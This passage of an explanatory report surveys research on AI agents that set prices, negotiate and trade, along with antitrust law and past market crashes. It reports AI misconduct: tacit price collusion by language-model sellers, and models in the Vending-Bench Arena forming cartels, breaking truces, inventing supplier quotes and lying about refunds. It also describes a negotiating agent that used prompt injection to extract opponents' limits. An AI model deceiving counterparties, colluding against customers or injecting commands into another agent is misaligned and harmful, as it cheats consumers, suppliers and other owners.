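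More sellers should also make high prices harder to hold, since an undercutter can take customers from several rivals at once. In the market of Fish and colleagues, the formula gives a threshold for δ of about 0.39 with two sellers and 0.56 with four. The figure of 36 per cent for three sellers looks odd next to these thresholds. Part of the reason may be that extra sellers lower the competitive price and raise the price a monopolist would charge, which widens the gap between the two. Keppo and colleagues report that three agents took longer to settle than two, and that with five, prices did not stay high within the length of the experiment.

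Except in the Q-learning pairings, the agents still belonged to one family of models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four firms in a market and gave them cheap models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, for 200 rounds, and the firms could not communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In the table, a market scores 100 per cent if its firms earn the monopoly profit and 0 per cent if they earn the competitive profit.

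| Models in the market | Average price | Share of the possible extra profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
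| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

Mixing the models did not generally lower profits. Mixing Gemini with Claude or with DeepSeek produced higher profits than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, while the market with one of each model had much lower profits than its average. None of the seven differences for particular mixtures remained significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one mixture.

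A low profit doesn't by itself prove competition. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying. The Gemini markets had a similar problem in four runs, where all the agents opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement.

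Such cases make it doubtful that threats keep these prices high. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. The DeepSeek agents took advantage of this. In markets shared with Gemini, they charged about six cents less and earned considerably more. Prices may stay high because most agents don't test whether undercutting would work. If so, a single firm could bring prices down by deploying a more opportunistic agent.

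Lee used the cheapest models at their lowest reasoning setting, and stronger models may behave differently. But GPT-5.2 also kept prices high at its high reasoning setting, so greater ability alone does not seem to restore competition.

### Attempts to bring prices down

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three remedies. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents with the profit version of the instructions scored 0.57 without any remedy.

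The mildest remedy was a warning in the agents' instructions that the market was being monitored, and it lowered the score to 0.24. The second reduced an agent's profit by a penalty that grew the longer prices stayed above the competitive level. The agents did not know about the penalty and saw only lower profits, yet their score fell to 0.08. The third added a seller whose prices varied at random around the original competitive price. The agents then set prices below the competitive level for a market with such a seller, and their score fell to −0.37.

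Garra ran each condition only seven times and calls the estimates exploratory. The penalty would also be hard to copy outside a simulation, because its formula uses the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator doesn't know. With the undercutting instructions and no remedy, the score was −0.17. The wording therefore mattered about as much as the regulation, but a seller has little reason to choose wording that lowers everybody's profits.

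Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such instructions. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of agents chose quantities. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

### Algorithmic pricing in real markets

Most field studies cover older kinds of software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose when both stations in a local duopoly adopted it, but not when only one did. The estimated increase was 28 per cent in an early version of the study. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how a station set prices, such as how often it changed them.

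Fast repricing can raise prices even if sellers don't punish each other for undercutting. Brown and MacKay (2023) studied online retailers, some of which could change prices much more often than others. A slow seller knows that a fast rival will respond to a low price with a low price of its own, so the slow seller does better to post a higher one.

In the price-competition example from the previous section, each seller charges $22 above cost and earns $484 when both set prices at the same moment. If a slow seller has to post its price first and a fast one can respond, the slow seller charges about $23.57 above cost and earns about $486, while the fast one charges about $22.39 above cost and earns about $501. Both gain at their customers' expense, but the fast seller gains more, so each would rather be the fast one.

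Musolff (2022) found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Programs that always undercut each other would drive the price as low as it could go, so some sellers set theirs to return to a high price at intervals, and rivals' programs then raised their prices too. The sellers had to choose that rule, whereas the language models in the experiments reached high prices without one.

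Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and co-authors (2026), who found that artificial intelligence's share of pricing jobs had grown more than tenfold since 2010. Firms that adopted it also raised their markups faster. The software may not have caused the increase, since firms with growing market power may be more likely to invest in it.

There is still no field evidence on pricing by language models. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues note that such deployments are too recent to provide large-scale public data. The experiments show that off-the-shelf models can keep prices high in simple markets, but not how often this happens where products change, new sellers enter and customers look elsewhere.

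### What competition law can reach

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Courts can infer one from circumstances, but similar prices alone are not enough, because each seller may be responding independently to public prices. With human sellers, investigators look for emails and meetings. Two agents that never exchange a message leave no such records, and their owners may not know what strategy the agents are following. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no.

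Agents with a private channel, like Anthropic's, are easier to deal with because their messages could serve as evidence. A court might still have to decide whether an agreement between agents binds owners who never asked for it.

The best-known American case involved RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its software used competing landlords' private data to align their rents. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement in which RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data when recommending rents, and to use private data to train its models only if the data was at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. Because the two sides settled before trial, no court decided whether RealPage's methods had been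 illegal.

Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind this case. The support is only partial, because they withheld competitors' past prices. In online retail, current prices are public, and a regulator could hardly hide them from sellers without also hiding them from customers.

Some American states have since passed laws on pricing software. Since January 2026, California has prohibited firms from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. The law covers tools that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. New York's law, in force since December 2025, is narrower but stricter. It bars landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from several owners.

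The European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so its authorities can act against looser forms of coordination. But firms remain free to adapt independently to what their competitors do. In guidelines from 2023, the European Commission treats a pricing algorithm much like an employee, so a firm that controls one is liable for what it does. The firm can't escape a cartel charge by blaming the software, but the authorities still have to prove unlawful coordination.

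None of these rules clearly covers two firms whose separate agents read public prices and stop undercutting each other. Lawmakers who wanted to cover that case would have to decide which firm to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents did most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged slightly less. A rule that penalized the firm that led prices up would miss the firms that profited most. If the rule targeted the largest profits instead, it would punish firms for charging less than their rivals.

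## Who gains when agents bargain and trade for rival owners?

The pricing agents in the previous section posted prices that any customer could accept or decline. A negotiating agent has to agree on terms with one counterpart, and a price that is better for one owner is worse for the other.

### What a bargaining agent has to do

Suppose a seller will take no less than $40 for a used chair and a buyer will pay no more than $60. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no deal, and this interval is called the bargaining range. The trade creates a total gain of $20, and the price determines how they split it. At $50, each gains $10. A better agent for the seller might get $56, which gives the seller $16 and leaves the buyer $4.

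Each agent knows only its own owner's limit, so it has to estimate the other side's limit, choose its offers and decide when to walk away. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40, and its agent thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $80. If the agent can make one final offer, asking for $50 succeeds three times in four and gains the seller $7.50 on average. Asking for $60 succeeds only half the time but raises the average gain to $10, while asking for $70 lowers it to $7.50 again. The seller's best offer is $60, even though nearly all the buyers who refuse it would have paid more than $40.

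A seller's agent that learned the buyer's limit could ask for almost exactly that amount without risking the deal, so owners have reason to keep their limits secret.

Aggressive offers can bring larger gains even when many are rejected. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had humans, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that work with explicit probabilities) play the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected.

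### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents haggled over people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings and negotiated on Slack without consulting their owners.

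Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Nobody carried out the deals from the mixed markets, so no one lost money by having the weaker agent.

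The weaker agent, Haiku, did worse by measured results. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that the estimates cover only completed deals and may overstate the advantage if Opus also found better opportunities.

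The two price effects almost cancel, so by these estimates the price would rise by only 23 cents if both owners switched from Haiku to Opus. Better agents did not clearly create more trade. The four markets closed 782 deals, an average of about 196 each, and the real all-Opus market closed slightly fewer than that average. Opus users in the mixed markets may have got some of their additional deals at the expense of Haiku users.

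The owners hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the survey could have missed a real preference, and someone may reasonably accept slightly worse prices for things they like more. But these employees saw the results of all four markets side by side, while an ordinary owner would see only one result and have even less chance of noticing a difference.

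### Buying from a shop's agent

Several months earlier, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had simulated purchases in which both the buyer and the seller used an agent. They tested nine models, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier, on 50 real products ranging from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Every pair of models negotiated over each product with five buyer budgets, from 20 per cent above the list price to 20 per cent below the seller's cost.

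To measure what a weak agent costs its owner, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing in this table had completed.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from list price | Average payment compared with the strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% more |
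| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

Having a weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were about equal. The list price may explain the difference. When both agents were strong, they settled only 6 per cent below it, so a weak buyer's agent that paid the list price would lose little more than that. Sellers had no comparable protection until the price fell to their cost.

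The table also understates the effect on sellers' profits. Suppose an item lists for $100 and costs the seller $80. A 6 per cent discount leaves a profit of $14, but a 17 per cent discount leaves only $3.

Total profit depended on both the price an agent got and the number of deals it closed. OpenAI's o3 moved prices furthest in its owner's favour but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 balanced the two better and made the largest total profit, about 13 times that of GPT-3.5.

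Some agents agreed to prices above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models newer than GPT-3.5 did so in at most 3 per cent. As sellers, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5 also accepted prices below cost more often than the others. No agent exceeded the budget when it was at least as high as the list price. Many of the breaches came when the researchers had set the budget below the seller's cost, so that no price could suit both sides and the agent should have walked away. Some agents instead kept asking for a discount until the negotiation ran out of rounds, even after the seller had named a final price.

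When the buyer could afford it, several models made a different error, sometimes paying more than the list price. Typically, the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer's agent revealed its budget despite instructions not to, and the seller raised its price towards that figure.

Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with the largest budgets won discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than agents with the smallest budgets did. They take this as a sign that agents with larger budgets bargain less hard. But part of the gap arises because an agent whose budget is below the list price can only stay within budget by getting a discount.

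These error rates come from models that newer ones have replaced. An owner can also prevent overspending by giving the agent a payment card with a limit. But a $60 limit would not stop an agent from paying $58 for a chair it could have bought for $50. Such losses persisted in Project Deal, which used newer models, and Anthropic describes its results as similar to those of Zhu and colleagues.

### How much the instructions matter

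Owners can also try to improve an agent by giving it better instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT modelled on Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, which compared strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Over all rounds, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

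The rental and job negotiations covered several issues at once, so agents could increase the total gain as well as divide it. If a tenant cares most about the moving date and a landlord about the length of the lease, each can give way on the point that matters less to them.

GPT-4.5 scored every set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness and self-advocacy. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms in their deals, but their negotiations broke down more often. The chair example has the same trade-off, since asking a higher price earns more from each buyer who accepts, but fewer accept.

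Participants wrote the instructions themselves, so warmth may not have caused the better results. People who wrote warm instructions might also have written more careful ones. All the negotiations were also one-off, and an agent known to give way might do worse when it meets the same rivals again. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (Walsh), the MIT professor Jared Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating anyway.

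The overall winner's instructions made it work through its goals, acceptable prices and the other side's likely priorities before it made an offer, and hide that reasoning. Another agent did very well at claiming value by using prompt injection, which means planting text that the other side's model treats as a command. It got opponents to reveal what they were prepared to offer, then held out for those terms. Its opponents rated the experience so poorly that it came in the bottom 12 per cent on that measure, which lowered its overall ranking. A firm that doesn't expect to deal with the same counterpart again might not mind the bad rating.

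In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. The market was too small to rule out a modest effect. The instruction was also brief, and much less detailed than the preparation that won the MIT competition.

### Rival businesses in one market

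A longer relationship gives an agent more opportunities to cooperate with a rival or cheat it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench to test them on long tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The agent starts with $500, according to Futurism. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut each other or make deals, as Andon's Lukas Petersson explained in a talk published by AI Engineer.

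In July 2026 Andon Labs tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately undercut them by lowering its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. The lower price saved customers only a cent a bottle.

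TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not mention this for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business on its own initiative and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

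Suppliers and customers lost out too. Opus 5 invented competing quotes to get lower prices from suppliers. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs and ignored complaints that called for a refund. It recognised that price-fixing could break American antitrust law but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products.

Earlier Claude models had behaved in similar ways, and their behavior did not improve steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* says that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and did none of the other things. The next month, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival and had planned to make a competitor dependent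 on it for stock. It was also the only model to initiate price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

It is less clear that dishonesty made money. In April, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who has a stake in the comparison, cited Andon's results as showing that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Opus 4.8, however, behaved better than its predecessors and performed worse. The post on Opus 4.8 reports that at its highest effort setting the model had to condense its memory more than twice as often as Opus 4.7, which may have hurt its results. The models differ in too many respects for these comparisons to isolate the effect of honesty.

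All of this happened in a simulation, and the models may have behaved differently because they suspected this. Anthropic had reported shortly before that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. According to TechFeed's summary, Petersson responds that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business.

### Do unequal agents widen inequality?

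The experiments support one part of the argument that agents will widen inequality: a better agent gets its owner a better price. Project Deal adds that the owner of a worse agent may not notice and so has little reason to replace it. The argument also depends on better-off people and firms having the better agents. Neither Project Deal nor the consumer study tested this, because the researchers decided who got which model.

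Firms are plausibly more likely than households to use strong agents, because they can spread the cost over many more deals. Suppose a stronger agent costs $500 more to set up and improves each deal by $2.50, about the difference in Project Deal. It pays for itself after 200 deals. A shop that makes 200 such deals a day recovers the money in a day, while a household that makes 20 a year needs ten years. Zhu and colleagues also worry about shoppers whose devices run a small model while large merchants use powerful ones in the cloud.

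Some of the advantage of having a better agent may spread to other owners. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the 2025 study, is an open model that anyone with enough hardware can run, and anyone who obtains a good set of instructions can copy it. If both sides have equally good agents, Project Deal suggests that prices return to roughly where they started. Both sides then pay for better agents without gaining an edge over each other, but neither can safely go back to a weaker agent alone.

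Defenders of cheap agents reply that such agents should be compared with having no negotiator. Many people dislike haggling or don't have time for it. In Project Deal, 46 per cent of the participants surveyed said they would pay for an agent to negotiate for them. Vaccaro and colleagues cite Walmart, which uses an automated platform to negotiate supplier contracts that are too numerous for its staff to handle individually. Some of those suppliers may now be able to discuss terms they previously had to accept or refuse. But neither Project Deal nor the consumer study included people who negotiated for themselves, so they can't show how much a weak agent helps.

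Who gains depends largely on whether people in that market already bargained before they had agents. People already haggle over cars, houses and salaries, so someone who would have accepted the first offer could gain from even a mediocre agent. But most shops charge everyone the same price, which protects people who are bad at bargaining. If a shop that used to charge everyone $50 starts negotiating, customers with strong agents might pay $46, while those with weak agents might pay $54, which is $4 more than they paid without an agent.

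## Can trading agents make a financial market unstable?

Share trading is an even more automated form of bargaining. On a modern exchange, programs post the prices at which their owners will buy or sell, and other programs accept those prices within a fraction of a second. Most of these programs follow rules that people wrote, and few are AI agents in the full sense. But they have competed at machine speed for longer than agents in any other market, so they show what can go wrong when nobody can check each move.

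### How a speed race works

Exchanges rely on market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell the same share all day and earn the small gap between their two prices. Suppose a market maker in London offers to sell a share for £10.00. In Chicago, the price of a contract on American shares jumps, and every trading firm can work out that the London share is now worth £10.02. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the old offer, while rival programs send orders to buy at £10.00. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a rival's order arrives before the cancellation, the rival gains 2p a share at the market maker's expense.

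All the firms in this race have the same information, but one still wins because the exchange has to put one message first. If ten firms are equally fast and one of them is a market maker trying to cancel its quote, it fails nine times in ten. The market maker covers the expected loss by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for the race.

Most market data don't reveal these races because they leave out the orders that failed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. It covers 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contains 2.2 billion messages, according to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. There were on average 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for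 each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's and won only because of random delays inside the exchange's computers.

Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races worked like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on all other trading, or £5 on every £100,000. The researchers estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

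Firms compete for those microseconds with microwave links and specialised hardware. Frequent batch auctions would remove most of the reason to do so. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if the news came within a particular 10 microseconds of the interval, a chance of one in 10,000. Otherwise the market maker would have time to cancel. If it didn't cancel, the rivals would have to outbid each other in the same auction, which would push the price towards £10.02. Aquilina and his co-authors calculate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. The auctions would not return control to people, because a tenth of a second is far too short for a person to judge an order.

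### The Flash Crash

The speed race makes trading slightly more expensive, but it doesn't by itself make prices collapse. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed, and most of the fall reversed within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated. Their staffs published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September.

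Investors were already nervous about Europe's economy. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The company automated the sale with a program set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

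High-frequency traders, firms that trade by computer and hold what they buy only briefly, bought contracts and resold them, often to each other. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the official findings, singles out this loop as the cause of the crash.

In a simplified calculation, the strength of such a loop depends on how often contracts are resold. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands m times in the next minute, counting the original sale. Each contract of volume then leads to 0.09 × m contracts of volume a minute later. If m is 2, that is 0.18, and the effect soon dies out. If m is above about 11, it is more than 1, so volume and sales keep growing until the program runs out of contracts to sell.

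Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of total volume, according to the official timeline quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Their holdings grew by only about 200 contracts, so they traded about 135 contracts for every one they added.

The fall spread from futures to shares because traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that some high-frequency firms' programs then stopped trading altogether. With so few buyers left, some shares briefly traded for a penny.

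People still dispute how much each step mattered. In *Crash Cart* (2010), the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". Others have blamed currency movements, a hedge fund's large purchase of options, or firms that flooded exchanges with orders to slow down their competitors. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016.

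The fund company's program was designed to make up only about 9 per cent of the volume, which is one objection to the official account. But the program's share of the net selling was probably much larger, because much of the volume came from the same contracts passing back and forth.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update. A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the setting for the new feature activated an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old feature was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order. But Knight had moved the function that counted the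 shares in 2005 and never retested the old code, so the server kept sending orders.

In 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty feature, but staff generally didn't read messages of that type. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't linked to the program that sent the orders. If the unwanted positions had built up at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

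Knight had no procedure for halting the program, so its technicians tried to find the fault while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same fault on those servers. The staff were on the loop in that they could watch the positions grow, but they had no quick way to stop the trades.

### Agents that learn to trade less

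The programs in both episodes followed fixed rules. Evidence on how learning algorithms trade against each other comes from simulations, because researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms (Goldstein, 2026, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*).

Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $30 more than its current price, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy between them. If each buys the most profitable amount given the other's purchases, each buys 10,000 shares. The price rises by $20, and each makes $10 a share, or $100,000. If each bought only 7,500, the price would rise by $15, and each would make $112,500. But each could earn more by buying extra shares while the other held back, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Their restraint would also make the price less accurate, leaving it $15 below the share's value instead of $10.

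Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, let Q-learning programs play the speculators in a fuller version of this market, which also contained a market maker, investors who ignored the news, and noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. The programs could not communicate, yet they earned more than they would have under competition when there was little noise trading or a lot, but not when there was a moderate amount.

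When there was little noise, the price showed whether somebody had traded too much. The programs learned to hold back while the price stayed near its expected level and, if it moved too far away, to trade aggressively for a time. Sellers can use the same kind of threat to keep prices high.

When there was a lot of noise, speculators could no longer reliably detect cheating from the price. The researchers prove that even fully rational speculators could not sustain the scheme by threats under those conditions. The programs still avoided aggressive trades, because of a bias in how they learn. An aggressive trade can win or lose a great deal, depending on what the noise traders do. A program that has bad luck with such trades stops making them, so its estimate of their value stays too low, while a program that has good luck continues and later results correct its estimate. Over time, the programs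 abandon the aggressive strategies. Dou and his co-authors call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept, and all their programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. A firm with a better algorithm could break up the collusion that depends on biased learning. The researchers think this is unlikely, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. But the speed race suggests that firms would upgrade anyway. Trading firms kept buying faster equipment even though their rivals did the same, since a firm that stayed slow would have lost more races.

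### Agents that plan

Trading less makes prices less accurate and the market harder to trade in, but it doesn't cause crashes. In a second set of simulations, the same three researchers gave the programs the ability to plan by estimating how a trade now will change the market they face later. They also added trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The results appear in Dou (2026), *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, and, for general readers, in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026).

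The planning programs learned to create bubbles and profit from them. In a made-up example, good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. The speculators buy until the price is above $110, the trend followers see the rise and buy too, and the price reaches $120. The speculators then sell, and the trend followers lose money when the price falls back to $110.

This is difficult to coordinate. Once the price is high, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If a large bubble never forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who failed to play its part. The programs overcame both problems without communicating by learning rules that tied their trades to earlier price movements. They settled on this strategy when trend following was strong.

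Language models might themselves follow trends when they trade. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), traders run by language models expected past price movements to continue, as many people do, and bubbles formed. The models also acted on their expectations more consistently than human investors, whose trades often have little to do with their stated beliefs. Warning the models about such biases made the bubbles significantly smaller, but an owner who profits from a rising market may not want to add that warning to the instructions.

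Goldstein argues that these experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because the algorithms can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. This is true of the Q-learning programs, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one, where new firms enter, traders use different algorithms, and someone who notices a bubble can bet against it. The planning study includes such traders but limits how much they can trade.

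### When agents make the same choice

Agents could also disrupt a market without any strategy, by doing the same thing at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work together on a computer game. Each had to name its own branch, a separate working copy of the code, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

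In a market, similar choices matter because opposite orders no longer cancel out. Suppose N agents each place an order whose size varies with standard deviation σ, and any two orders have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the total is

σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

If 100 agents each buy or sell one share at random, the typical imbalance between buying and selling is 10 shares. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.25, it is about 51, and if they all do the same thing it is 100. Once choices are correlated, adding more agents does little to reduce the imbalance relative to the number of agents.

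Anthropic's agents had identical instructions and no reason to choose differently, whereas traders have a reason to because whoever buys after everyone else pays a higher price. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different information and run on different models. The job queue may be the closer comparison, because traders who all want to sell at once are also competing for limited capacity, namely the small number of buyers.

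Experiments on investment decisions have had mixed results. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes a study by the MIT economist Andrew Lo and colleagues that gave seven language models 64 variations on a stock's price and prospects. The more capable the model, the more similar its judgements were across the variations. By contrast, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, found language models hard to predict when agents had to decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. The language models never withdrew when the fund's investments were strong, but they failed to coordinate when the outlook was middling. All the Q-learning agents withdrew even when the investments were strong.

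After losing money by staying in the fund, the Q-learning agents gave up on that strategy, much as Dou and colleagues' agents gave up on aggressive trades. The same bias can therefore lead to tacit collusion in one market and a run on a fund in another.

Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen studied nearly one million institutional fund holdings, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*. They found that portfolios had become more alike as AI spread through the industry, especially among firms that used it more. This doesn't prove that AI caused the change, and funds with similar holdings won't necessarily sell on the same day. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a model in which the danger grows faster than AI adoption, but only because adoption also changes how strongly orders move prices. If the effect of orders on prices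 stays constant, the danger grows in proportion to adoption.

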